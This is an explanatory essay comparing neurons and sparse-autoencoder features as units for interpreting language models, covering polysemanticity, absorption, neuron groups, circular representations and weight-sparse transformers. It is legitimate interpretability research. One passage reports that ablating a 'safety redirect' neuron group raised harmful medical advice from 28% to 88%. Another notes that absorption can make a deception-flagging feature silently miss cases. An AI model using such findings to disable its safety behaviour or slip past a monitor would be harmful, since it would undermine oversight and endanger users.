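Researchers were reading single units of language models years before they trained sparse autoencoders on them. In 2017, Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever described a unit that tracked whether a product review was favourable, in a network trained only to predict the next character (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*). In 2020, *Zoom In*, published on Distill by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, treated the neurons of InceptionV1, an early image model, as components of circuits connected by weights. It also helped make polysemantic neurons well known, with the example of one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

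In 2021, Geva and colleagues applied this approach to transformers by describing an MLP layer as a memory, in which each neuron's reading direction is a key and its writing direction is the stored value. For example, a neuron's key might match the phrase "as well" and its value might promote "as" as the next word. A researcher can therefore look for a neuron's meaning in the text that matches its key and the words its value promotes. However, the formula allows a key to match several unrelated kinds of text.

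The next obstacle was labour, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI addressed in 2023 with the automated test that Templeton and colleagues later applied to features. One language model explains a unit, and another simulates the unit's activations from the explanation. In 2024 Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research lab, fine-tuned dedicated models for both jobs. But in the early OpenAI results, only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL were interpretable by the project's most generous measure, and results like this helped to push the field towards dictionaries.

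### Parts the model already has

The simplest argument for neurons is that the model computes with them. If changing a neuron's activation changes the output, that is an effect inside the original model. A dictionary leaves part of each activation unexplained, and this remainder can matter to the behaviour under study. When Arora and colleagues built circuits from SAE features, they followed the usual procedure of including the reconstruction error as a separate node whenever its estimated effect was large enough. These error nodes, which neuron circuits do not have, may be important but have no labels.

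Neurons also give researchers a fixed reference. Neuron 5,000 in layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B is the same for everyone who downloads the model, so two laboratories can check each other's descriptions of it. The features of a dictionary depend on its size, its sparsity penalty and its random seed. A small dictionary may have one feature for sport where a larger one has separate features for tennis and cricket, which is known as splitting. In absorption, a general feature does not activate where a more specific one does, so a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "seven" because "seven" has its own feature.

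This stability holds only within a single model. Features matched better than neurons between the two models that Bricken and colleagues compared. Even within one model, researchers have to agree on what counts as a neuron's activation. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), a study of whether models can report their own neuron activations, uses only the gate's value, $\sigma(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)$. The usual definition multiplies this by $w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$, so a neuron with an open gate and $w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$ near zero is active only by the study's definition.

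Neurons also exist at every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), so researchers can follow one through training without learning a dictionary. Cammarata followed a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". With a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, he would first have had to match the features in each one to those in the next.

Reading neurons directly doesn't explain attention, because neurons exist only in MLPs. The circuit method of Arora and colleagues treats attention patterns as constants, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the last token and affected the answer, but not why the attention sublayer moved it there. Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, expects researchers to need several tools. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he predicts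 a method that finds subspaces for the residual stream and a decomposition of the weights for attention, and he considers MLPs already fairly sparse and tractable. The objection about attention therefore stands, and neurons would be the unit of analysis only for MLP sublayers.

### Rereading the cat-and-car neuron

These advantages matter little if most neurons make no sense. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that most neurons do make sense. He helped propose superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons, but now thinks he and others misread the evidence. He says researchers can either study a network's neurons and circuits and test their explanations with experiments, or assume a list of features and train a second model to extract them. He believes the field turned to extraction because a few famous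 examples made networks look hopelessly tangled.

One of those examples was the cat-and-car neuron, which Cammarata now describes as a detector of V shapes. A label is easy to think up after looking at the pictures, so it should also predict the neuron's response to other pictures. The V-shape label does this fairly well. The neuron responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

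*Zoom In* gave a second example, a car detector whose output seemed to spread over several unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could supposedly recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. This seriously weakens the example, because storing a concept in superposition is useful only if something in the network can recover it.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, almost none of the original's neurons were interpretable, compared with 99–100% of the new version's. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were interpretable too. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. If a lack of space caused superposition, the smaller networks should have mixed unrelated concepts.

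For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a "pole", which corresponds to one half of a sign-split neuron. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Most of the apparent mixing comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related responses as it develops, like the one that went from "iy" to "do it yourself". Other neurons look mixed only because the text they respond to hasn't been translated or decoded. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his account of a neuron that responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

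The 90% figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, as thezvi points out. A better comparison stays with GPT-2 XL, where Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Even in this comparison, both the criterion and the tools have changed. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

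Nanda has a point. The history of the "do it yourself" neuron explains why its responses belong together, but someone who sees it active still can't tell whether the text contains the phrase or just the letters "iy". A grouping with a reason behind it is easier to learn and predict than an arbitrary one, but it doesn't give the neuron a single meaning. The essay's result about small vision models also doesn't fit every small language model. By analogy, the 512-neuron layer that Bricken and colleagues studied should have had broad but sensible neurons, but one of them responds to Korean text and HTTP requests, among other things, which doesn't obviously fit that description.

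The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), defines a neuron's job more carefully. It traces which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then groups the neuron's activations into "modes" that share these connections. Two kinds of text count as the same job if the network handles them in the same way, whether or not English has a word for what they have in common. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either one mode or one that was responsible for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The paper accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so it claims only that a neuron has few jobs, which is weaker than the essay's claim and easier to defend.

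It may also be possible to split a mixed unit without introducing reconstruction error. *DUNE* (2026) divides a unit's incoming weights among several subunits that always add up to the original. However, its language-model experiments, on Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B, split coordinates of the MLP output. Each coordinate is already a sum over thousands of neurons, so these results are not direct evidence about neurons.

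### Gates, experts and weak activations

Newer architectures may make neurons easier to read. In a gated MLP, a neuron activates strongly only when both factors, $g$ and $u$, are large. If both are 0.2, the activation is about 0.02, and if both are 4, it is about 15.7. Increasing the inputs twentyfold increases the output 700-fold, whereas a ReLU neuron's output would increase only twentyfold. Strong activations should therefore stand out more from the background.

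Mixture-of-experts models go further by replacing one large MLP with many small ones, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, and all the neurons in the others stay off. Most of the active neurons in the chosen experts may also be unnecessary. When Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

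Some neurons seem to specialise without any special architecture. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) examined trained MLPs of 4,096 neurons on clustered data. A substantial fraction of the neurons were active mainly on inputs from one cluster, whichever nonlinearity the network used. This shows that ordinary training can produce specialised neurons, but not that it does so on internet text, which is much less tidy than clustered data.

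The sparsity result is also the main reply to the common objection that weak activations are hard to explain. A label based on a neuron's strongest examples usually fits its weaker activations less well. Cammarata finds that the weaker activations are mostly responses to related material. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Tigges and colleagues add that weak activations matter less, since neurons have most of their downstream effect in the top and bottom 3% of their range.

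Larger models use a smaller share of their neurons per token, but a complete account of one token involves more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with size in all four families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, although in one of them, Granite, it rose only 1.4-fold.

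The same study complicates the argument from mixture-of-experts models. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other expert models, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. It is unclear whether the same happens in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose router depends much less on which token it is handling.

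An average loss can also hide rare but important effects. Nanda worries, Hindustan Times reports, that one can understand part of what a neuron does with no guarantee of understanding all of it. Tigges and colleagues can use their descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will be active in a passage, but the comparison is with random text, which is easier to rule out than text that nearly fits the description. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that interpretability is supposed to predict behaviour in untried situations. A description drawn from ordinary text may fail in those situations, and so may a dictionary feature's label, which is a reason for caution about both units.

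### Too many neurons to read

Even a circuit for one sentence can contain hundreds of neurons, and readers learn little from a diagram that large. Researchers usually simplify it by grouping units with similar roles into "supernodes". They used to do this by hand, but *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both the grouping and the labelling.

Their pipeline first finds the neurons that contribute most to the model's likeliest next tokens. It then computes two profiles for each neuron. If $a$ is the neuron's activation, $x^{(i)}$ the embedding of input token $i$, and $y_j$ the score of possible next token $j$, the profiles are

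$$\text{Attr}_i = x^{(i)}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial x^{(i)}}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = a\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial a}.$$

The first estimates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second estimates how much the neuron contributed to each possible output. Looking only at the words next to a strong activation would miss much of this. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens account well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

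Two neurons belong together if both profiles are similar. With $A$ and $C$ for the cosine similarities of the input and output profiles, and negative values set to zero, the combined score is

$$S = \frac{2AC}{A+C}.$$

For $A = 0.9$ and $C = 0.1$ this gives 0.18, while a plain average would give 0.5. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and another suppresses it, $C$ is negative and the score is zero, even if both respond to "Dallas". A clustering algorithm then forms the groups, and language models describe them. Each description's score is how well a simulator can predict the actual profiles from it, as in the method of Bills and colleagues.

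Arora and colleagues tested the descriptions on eight groups assembled by hand for the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For input profiles, the average correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.77 with the language model's descriptions and 0.78 with a human expert's. For output profiles, it was 0.81 with the language model's and 0.65 with the expert's. The language model's score is the best of 20 attempts, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

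The groups that the pipeline found and labelled by itself also had the effects that their labels suggest. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group for capital cities made "Texas" the top answer. In another experiment, a user in a hurry asks about five leftover pills, and the model gives harmful advice in 28% of its replies. Switching off a group of 13 neurons labelled as a safety redirect raised this to 88%, although more of the replies were incoherent (21%, up from 5%).

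The groups are less distinct than their labels make them look. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand, and on the capitals data the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when groups overlap, was only 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. Relying on groups also complicates the case for neurons. If a reader needs a group of neurons to find the concept "Texas", then the group is the unit of explanation, and a supporter of dictionaries could say that this is what a feature was meant to be. One difference is that the group consists of the model's own neurons, so a researcher can check each one individually.

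Feature circuits need grouping too. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give a language model the descriptions of features or neurons and ask it to group them. This recovered a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 capital-city prompts. By automated measures, the groups were as interpretable as those people made. As such tools improve, the number of units in a circuit matters less in choosing between neurons and features, since few people will read the raw diagram either way.

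### Neurons as the baseline

The most modest argument for neurons is that they need no extra training and introduce no approximation error, so a dictionary should have to outperform them by enough to justify its training and its errors. This argument holds even if individual neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A fair test should also use neurons in their best form, with positive and negative activations treated separately and weak activations removed. Ye and colleagues made the comparison for interpretability, Arora and colleagues for circuits, and Shabalin and Piotrowski for transcoders. All of them found neurons more competitive than their reputation suggested.

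The same habit is useful in small projects. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* is an exploratory attempt to steer Gemma 2 2B by changing neuron activations directly, without training any SAEs. A quick estimate of each neuron's effect worked well for choosing candidates but overestimated the effects of large changes. The neurons often had roles such as selecting an answer or suppressing generic words, which are harder to name than "French text". The project tested only one model and a few families of prompts, so it is thin evidence about neurons in general, but it shows that a researcher can check with little effort whether a dictionary is adding anything.

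Neurons also need a baseline, and the natural one is a random direction in the same space. If random directions are as easy to interpret as neurons, there is no special reason to study the neuron axes. Neurons could pass this test without being monosemantic. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) explicitly note that an axis can carry more information about a concept than a random direction does and still respond to several other concepts.

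## The case that neither is the right unit

A neuron can carry more information than a random direction, and a dictionary feature can be easier to label than a neuron, even if neither is the unit the network computes with. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) set a standard for that unit in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller meaningful ones). A model's neurons are a unique and complete set for its MLPs, because there is one fixed list of them and together they reproduce each layer exactly. But polysemantic neurons are hardly atomic. Researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would meet all three criteria.

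### What changes with the size of a dictionary

Larger dictionaries tend to split broad features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give an example from a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where one feature responds to tokens that begin with lowercase "l" and another to tokens that begin with uppercase "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, since both features are easy to find and either level of detail can be useful.

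Absorption is a worse problem. In another SAE for the same model, the feature for tokens beginning with S stays off for "short", and a separate feature for "short" supplies the missing information. The "short" feature's writing direction points only about a fifth as strongly along the "begins with S" direction as the S feature's does, but the "short" feature is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off affected the model's preference for S as the first letter far more than switching off any other feature did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from its writing direction, switching it off no longer had this effect.

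The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose "begins with S" and "short" correspond to directions $s$ and $t$, each of length one and at right angles, so that the token "short" produces the activation $s+t$. A dictionary can rebuild it in two ways:

$$s + t = 1\cdot s + 1\cdot t \quad(\text{penalty } 2\lambda), \qquad s+t = \sqrt2\cdot\frac{s+t}{\sqrt2} \quad(\text{penalty } 1.41\lambda).$$

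The merged feature is just as accurate and incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. The S feature then has to stay off for "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would include $s$ twice. In a toy experiment with four invented concepts, an SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when one concept occurred only with another.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. A researcher who relied on one feature to flag deceptive behaviour could therefore miss cases for no visible reason.

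Feature splitting need not come from the language model. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. One condition rules out a feature that is active only while another feature is active. A general feature for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) therefore cannot coexist with one for digits in base64, so an optimal dictionary splits the general feature whether or not the network represents the hierarchy. In the limit of very wide dictionaries, the splitting continues until every direction in the data has its own feature. The proof concerns ideal dictionaries, which real SAEs only approximate, but it gives no reason to expect the list of features to stabilise as dictionaries get wider.

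Leask and colleagues tested this with two methods. In one, SAE stitching, they insert a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature adds information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the feature duplicates information already there, so they use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sort features by how closely their decoder directions match those in the smaller dictionary.

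They applied this to eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE's error is much higher on tokens where that feature is active. The smaller SAEs are therefore incomplete, but that alone would only be a reason to train bigger ones.

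However, some features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features from the smaller ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with room for nine can learn a feature for each combination of colour and shape, and represent the blue square with just one. This is sparser but contains no new information.

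To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the writing directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and rebuilt the directions of 49,152 features, using about four units for each. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that include scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. To check the explanations, they showed a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five options. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's units also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

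Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of atomic features, because larger dictionaries both add missing concepts and merge existing ones. The evidence for merging is weaker than the Einstein example suggests. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the writing directions, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein that isn't a combination of broader concepts. The study also covered only two models and no very large dictionaries. Still, anyone who claims that a dictionary lists the model's true concepts now has to specify which dictionary, including its size and random seed.

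A defender of dictionaries can accept that they don't provide canonical units and still use them. "Dog" and "greyhound" are both reasonable concepts, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That works well for a researcher who wants to search for a concept or steer a model, but less well for one who wants to identify the model's parts. A defender of neurons can point out that the list of neurons is fixed, but that doesn't make them atomic.

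### Groups of neurons

If single neurons are too coarse and features learned from scratch depend on the dictionary, one compromise is to learn groups of neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, do this with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They record the activations of a layer's $d$ neurons on $n$ tokens as a matrix $A$, and approximate it as a product of two smaller matrices:

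$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Z\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times k},\quad Y\in\mathbb{R}^{k\times n},\quad Y\geq 0.$$

Each of the $k$ columns of $Z$ is a pattern of neurons that tend to be active together, with positive or negative weights. The matching row of $Y$ records how strongly the pattern is present on each token, so a researcher can see which text produced it. After each update, the method keeps only the largest entries in each column of $Z$ and sets the rest to zero, so that each pattern contains few neurons. Multiplying a column by the layer's output projection gives the direction that the pattern writes into the residual stream.

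Shafran and colleagues compared these groups with public SAEs trained on the MLP outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each unit, then wrote five sentences that expressed the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the groups matched the expressive sentences better than the neutral ones, and the groups generally scored about the same as the SAE features or higher. This test is fairly easy to pass, since a unit's average similarity to the expressive sentences only has to be slightly higher.

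The steering results are stronger. Shafran and colleagues amplified each unit while the model continued the phrase "I think that", and a language model scored the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. Neuron groups beat the SAE features in every layer tested. They also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. The comparison with SAE features may favour the groups, because 100 groups probably cover broader concepts than 100 features drawn at random from a large dictionary, and broad concepts may be easier to steer towards. An SAE trained on the same small dataset, with the same number of units, also did worse than the groups, but SAEs usually need far more data.

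The groups also show how neurons can combine. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons shared by all seven weekday groups raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons found only in the Sunday group raised the score of "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the scores of the other six. Shafran and colleagues suggest that feature splitting in SAEs may reflect the way the model builds specific concepts out of general ones. This doesn't contradict Dorrell. An ideal dictionary would split "weekday" into seven features however the model worked, so the evidence about the model comes from amplifying the neurons, not from the splitting.

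Supporters of either unit could count this method as theirs. Each group consists of ordinary neurons, and supporters of neurons already use automatic grouping to deal with large circuits. But $Z$ is a learned dictionary, and the features that Bricken and colleagues found were also weighted combinations of neurons. The main difference is that the sparsity constraint here limits the number of neurons in each unit, whereas an SAE limits the number of units active on each token. Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 groups per layer, so it is unclear whether the method could produce the detailed lists of features that made large dictionaries attractive.

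### Circles and other curved shapes

A neuron and a dictionary feature each read one direction, but some concepts may need several directions together. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place both the days of the week and the months around circles in calendar order.

Any two-dimensional representation can be written as two coordinates, so a test is needed for whether the two belong together. A representation is called reducible if some rotation and shift divides it into parts that are statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like separate breeds of dog. A circle can't be divided in either way, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values.

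If a network represents the seven days of the week as equally spaced points on a circle, a ReLU neuron with no bias that reads along the direction for Wednesday outputs 1 for Wednesday, $\cos 51.4° = 0.62$ for both Tuesday and Thursday, and 0 for the other four days. Because Tuesday and Thursday give the same output, recovering the position takes several neurons. An SAE could span the circle with four features, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, but a day halfway between the axes would activate two of them at 0.71 each, for a total penalty of 1.41. A feature dedicated to that day would reduce the penalty to 1. The penalty is therefore lowest when each day has its own feature, but a list of seven such features doesn't show that the days have an order.

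The order of the days around the circle matters if the model uses it to calculate. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They replaced the model's position on the circle with the position for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

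A single neuron or feature may also be the wrong unit for concepts that vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that activations for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B seem to lie on manifolds, which are curved surfaces of low dimension. An SAE can capture such a surface with a few features that are always active together, or with features that each cover a small region. The researchers found a mixture of the two, with many overlapping features, which makes the surface hard to see in any single feature. The curvature could also explain why steering with a single feature is often unreliable, since pushing an activation in a straight line takes it off the surface. They propose treating the whole surface as the unit.

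Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the positions between the days on the circle mean anything. In an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they moved the activation around the circle in equal steps. The model's predictions barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as one would expect from seven separate states. The positions in between don't represent time of day, since moving halfway towards the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction that tracks early and late changed it by one to two hours. They don't represent uncertainty about the day either, since a sentence like "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" produced an activation closer to the centre but still in line with one of the two days.

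So seven units may be a fair description of weekdays after all. Gupta and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can arrange cyclic concepts in a circle without using the circle to calculate. But weekdays are already discrete, so we can't infer much about colour or temperature from this result. It also doesn't contradict the intervention result of Engels and colleagues, which requires only that the seven positions matter.

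A defender of dictionaries can also point out that Engels and colleagues found the circles by clustering SAE features with similar writing directions, so the dictionary had divided the shape up but not lost it. Bhalla and colleagues likewise recover shapes by looking for features that are active together more or less often than chance would predict. A defender of neurons can reply that these circles are in the residual stream, which has no neurons, and that an MLP can use a circle only by reading it along its neurons' own directions. Someone who wants to know how the layer processes the circle therefore has to look at the neurons anyway. Neither reply provides a way to know in advance which features or neurons belong together.

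### Training a model to have clean neurons

All of these methods analyse an existing network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead train a network with mostly zero weights. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages spreading a concept over many neurons. They also limit activity to about a quarter of the units.

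Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss.

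One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind and another distinguishes double from single. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence than a small circuit diagram, because nobody had trained or pruned the model to fail in this way.

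Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In harder tasks, some nodes still serve several purposes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models remain uninterpreted.

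In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, then tested the rules on new text. They found reliable rules for 15% of the nonzero weights in the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model. Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no simple description.

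A more serious doubt comes from a researcher who repeated the experiments in February 2026 on models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as before, but pruning could also find circuits that the original model didn't use. In one nonsense task, the "correct" answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". In another circuit, pruning had removed the mechanism that makes an attention head focus on the name, and the circuit still worked with uniform attention.

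The clearest failure involved sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be a pronoun matching the first name. The pruning data contained only pairs of names with opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the first name, or by using the second and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must usually have relied on the first name. Many pruned circuits were almost always wrong on those sentences.

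These experiments set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used average values, which may give more faithful circuits. The experiments are also evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. But the 16-fold reduction was measured with that kind of pruning, so the measurement needs repeating with a method that checks whether the circuit works the same way as the full model.

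A defender of neurons could say the sparse models show that neurons can be clean when training encourages it, although if Cammarata is right about ordinary networks, the extra compute achieves much less than it seems to. A defender of dictionaries would object that a clean substitute doesn't explain the model people use. Gao and colleagues try to answer this objection with bridges, learned maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to predict a single quote. They note that each bridge is itself a kind of SAE, because it has a linear decoder and an encoder that keeps only the strongest activations.

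## Are a network's own axes special?

Labelling single neurons, grouping them, and training a model to have more interpretable ones all assume that a layer's own axes are better units of analysis than random directions in the same space. Dictionary learning doesn't need this assumption, because it searches all directions for useful ones.

### What a rotation changes

Suppose a researcher records a layer's activations in a matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per coordinate, and multiplies it by a random rotation $Q$:

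$$X' = XQ, \qquad QQ^{\top} = I, \qquad X'X'^{\top} = XQQ^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}.$$

The last equation means that every distance and angle between inputs stays the same, so a linear classifier that uses all the columns works equally well on $X$ and $X'$. Only measurements that take one column at a time can change. The rotation test applies such a measurement to both matrices, for example by counting the columns that track a known concept. If the scores are equal, the original axes are arbitrary.

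Rotating the axes can have a large effect. If a concept lies exactly along one of 4,096 axes, a random rotation spreads it over all of them. Its component on a typical new axis is about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, and its largest component is only about 0.06.

Researchers may call an axis special because the architecture or training treats it differently from other directions, because it recurs in separately trained models, or because it stands for a single concept. None of these properties implies the others. Suppose a layer represents 100 independent, equally strong concepts in 100 dimensions, and one neuron adds up four of them. The neuron's correlation with each of the four is 0.5, whereas a random direction mixes all 100 and typically has a correlation of about 0.1 with any one of them. The neuron therefore matches each of its four concepts more closely than a random direction typically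 would, even though it doesn't stand for a single concept.

### Rotating vision networks

Early evidence was against special axes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) analysed units in the higher layers of image classifiers by several methods and could not distinguish them from random combinations of units. They suggested that the space as a whole, rather than the individual units, carries the meaning.

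In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested the default hypothesis that a network's own axes are no easier to interpret than other directions. They counted how many visual concepts matched at least one unit in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognise scenes. They then rotated the layer's output by increasing amounts. A full random rotation reduced the count by 80%.

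The rotation took nothing away from the network's abilities. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output and $g$ is the rest of the network, a new network can undo the rotation before it continues:

$$r = Qf(x), \qquad g'(r) = g(Q^{\top}r) = g(f(x)).$$

Two networks can therefore compute the same function, one with many interpretable units and the other with few. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both networks it tested. For most concepts, the best single unit was also a better detector than the best rotated direction.

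The two sets of results may differ because the studies used different standards. The images that most activate a random direction can look alike in some way without matching any concept on a fixed list. Random directions still matched a fifth as many concepts as the real units, so a few convincing examples are not enough to show that a network's units are special.

Bau and colleagues rotated activations that had already passed through the nonlinearity. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated them beforehand, which is a more demanding test. They started with a small image classifier that was 92% accurate, rotated the values entering the first layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much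 as it did when they gave the frozen layers random weights, and it rose more for deeper layers, so a layer with a nonlinearity can't use an arbitrary set of axes.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports the same conclusion by changing the nonlinearity instead of the activations. When the activation functions were built around a different set of axes, the activations clustered around those axes instead of the usual ones. This is good causal evidence that the nonlinearity determines which directions are special, at least in the networks tested.

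### Whether separate networks find the same axes

A nonlinearity can favour a set of axes without determining what each one responds to. Brown and colleagues compared image networks that differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. They matched the neurons one to one to maximise total covariance, so that reordering the neurons would not count as a difference. The match was far from perfect and hardly improved when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

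The comparison with untrained networks doesn't isolate the effect of the axes, so it is weaker evidence against recurring axes than it looks. How well two units match depends on both the axes and the overall similarity of the two layers' activations, and training changes both. Rotating one trained network changes only the axes, so it is the better control.

Many standard comparisons of networks cannot detect the difference at all. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, contrast two ways of comparing activation matrices $X$ and $Y$ from networks of equal width:

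$$d_{\text{rot}} = \min_{Q}\,\lVert X - YQ\rVert, \qquad d_{\text{perm}} = \min_{P}\,\lVert X - YP\rVert.$$

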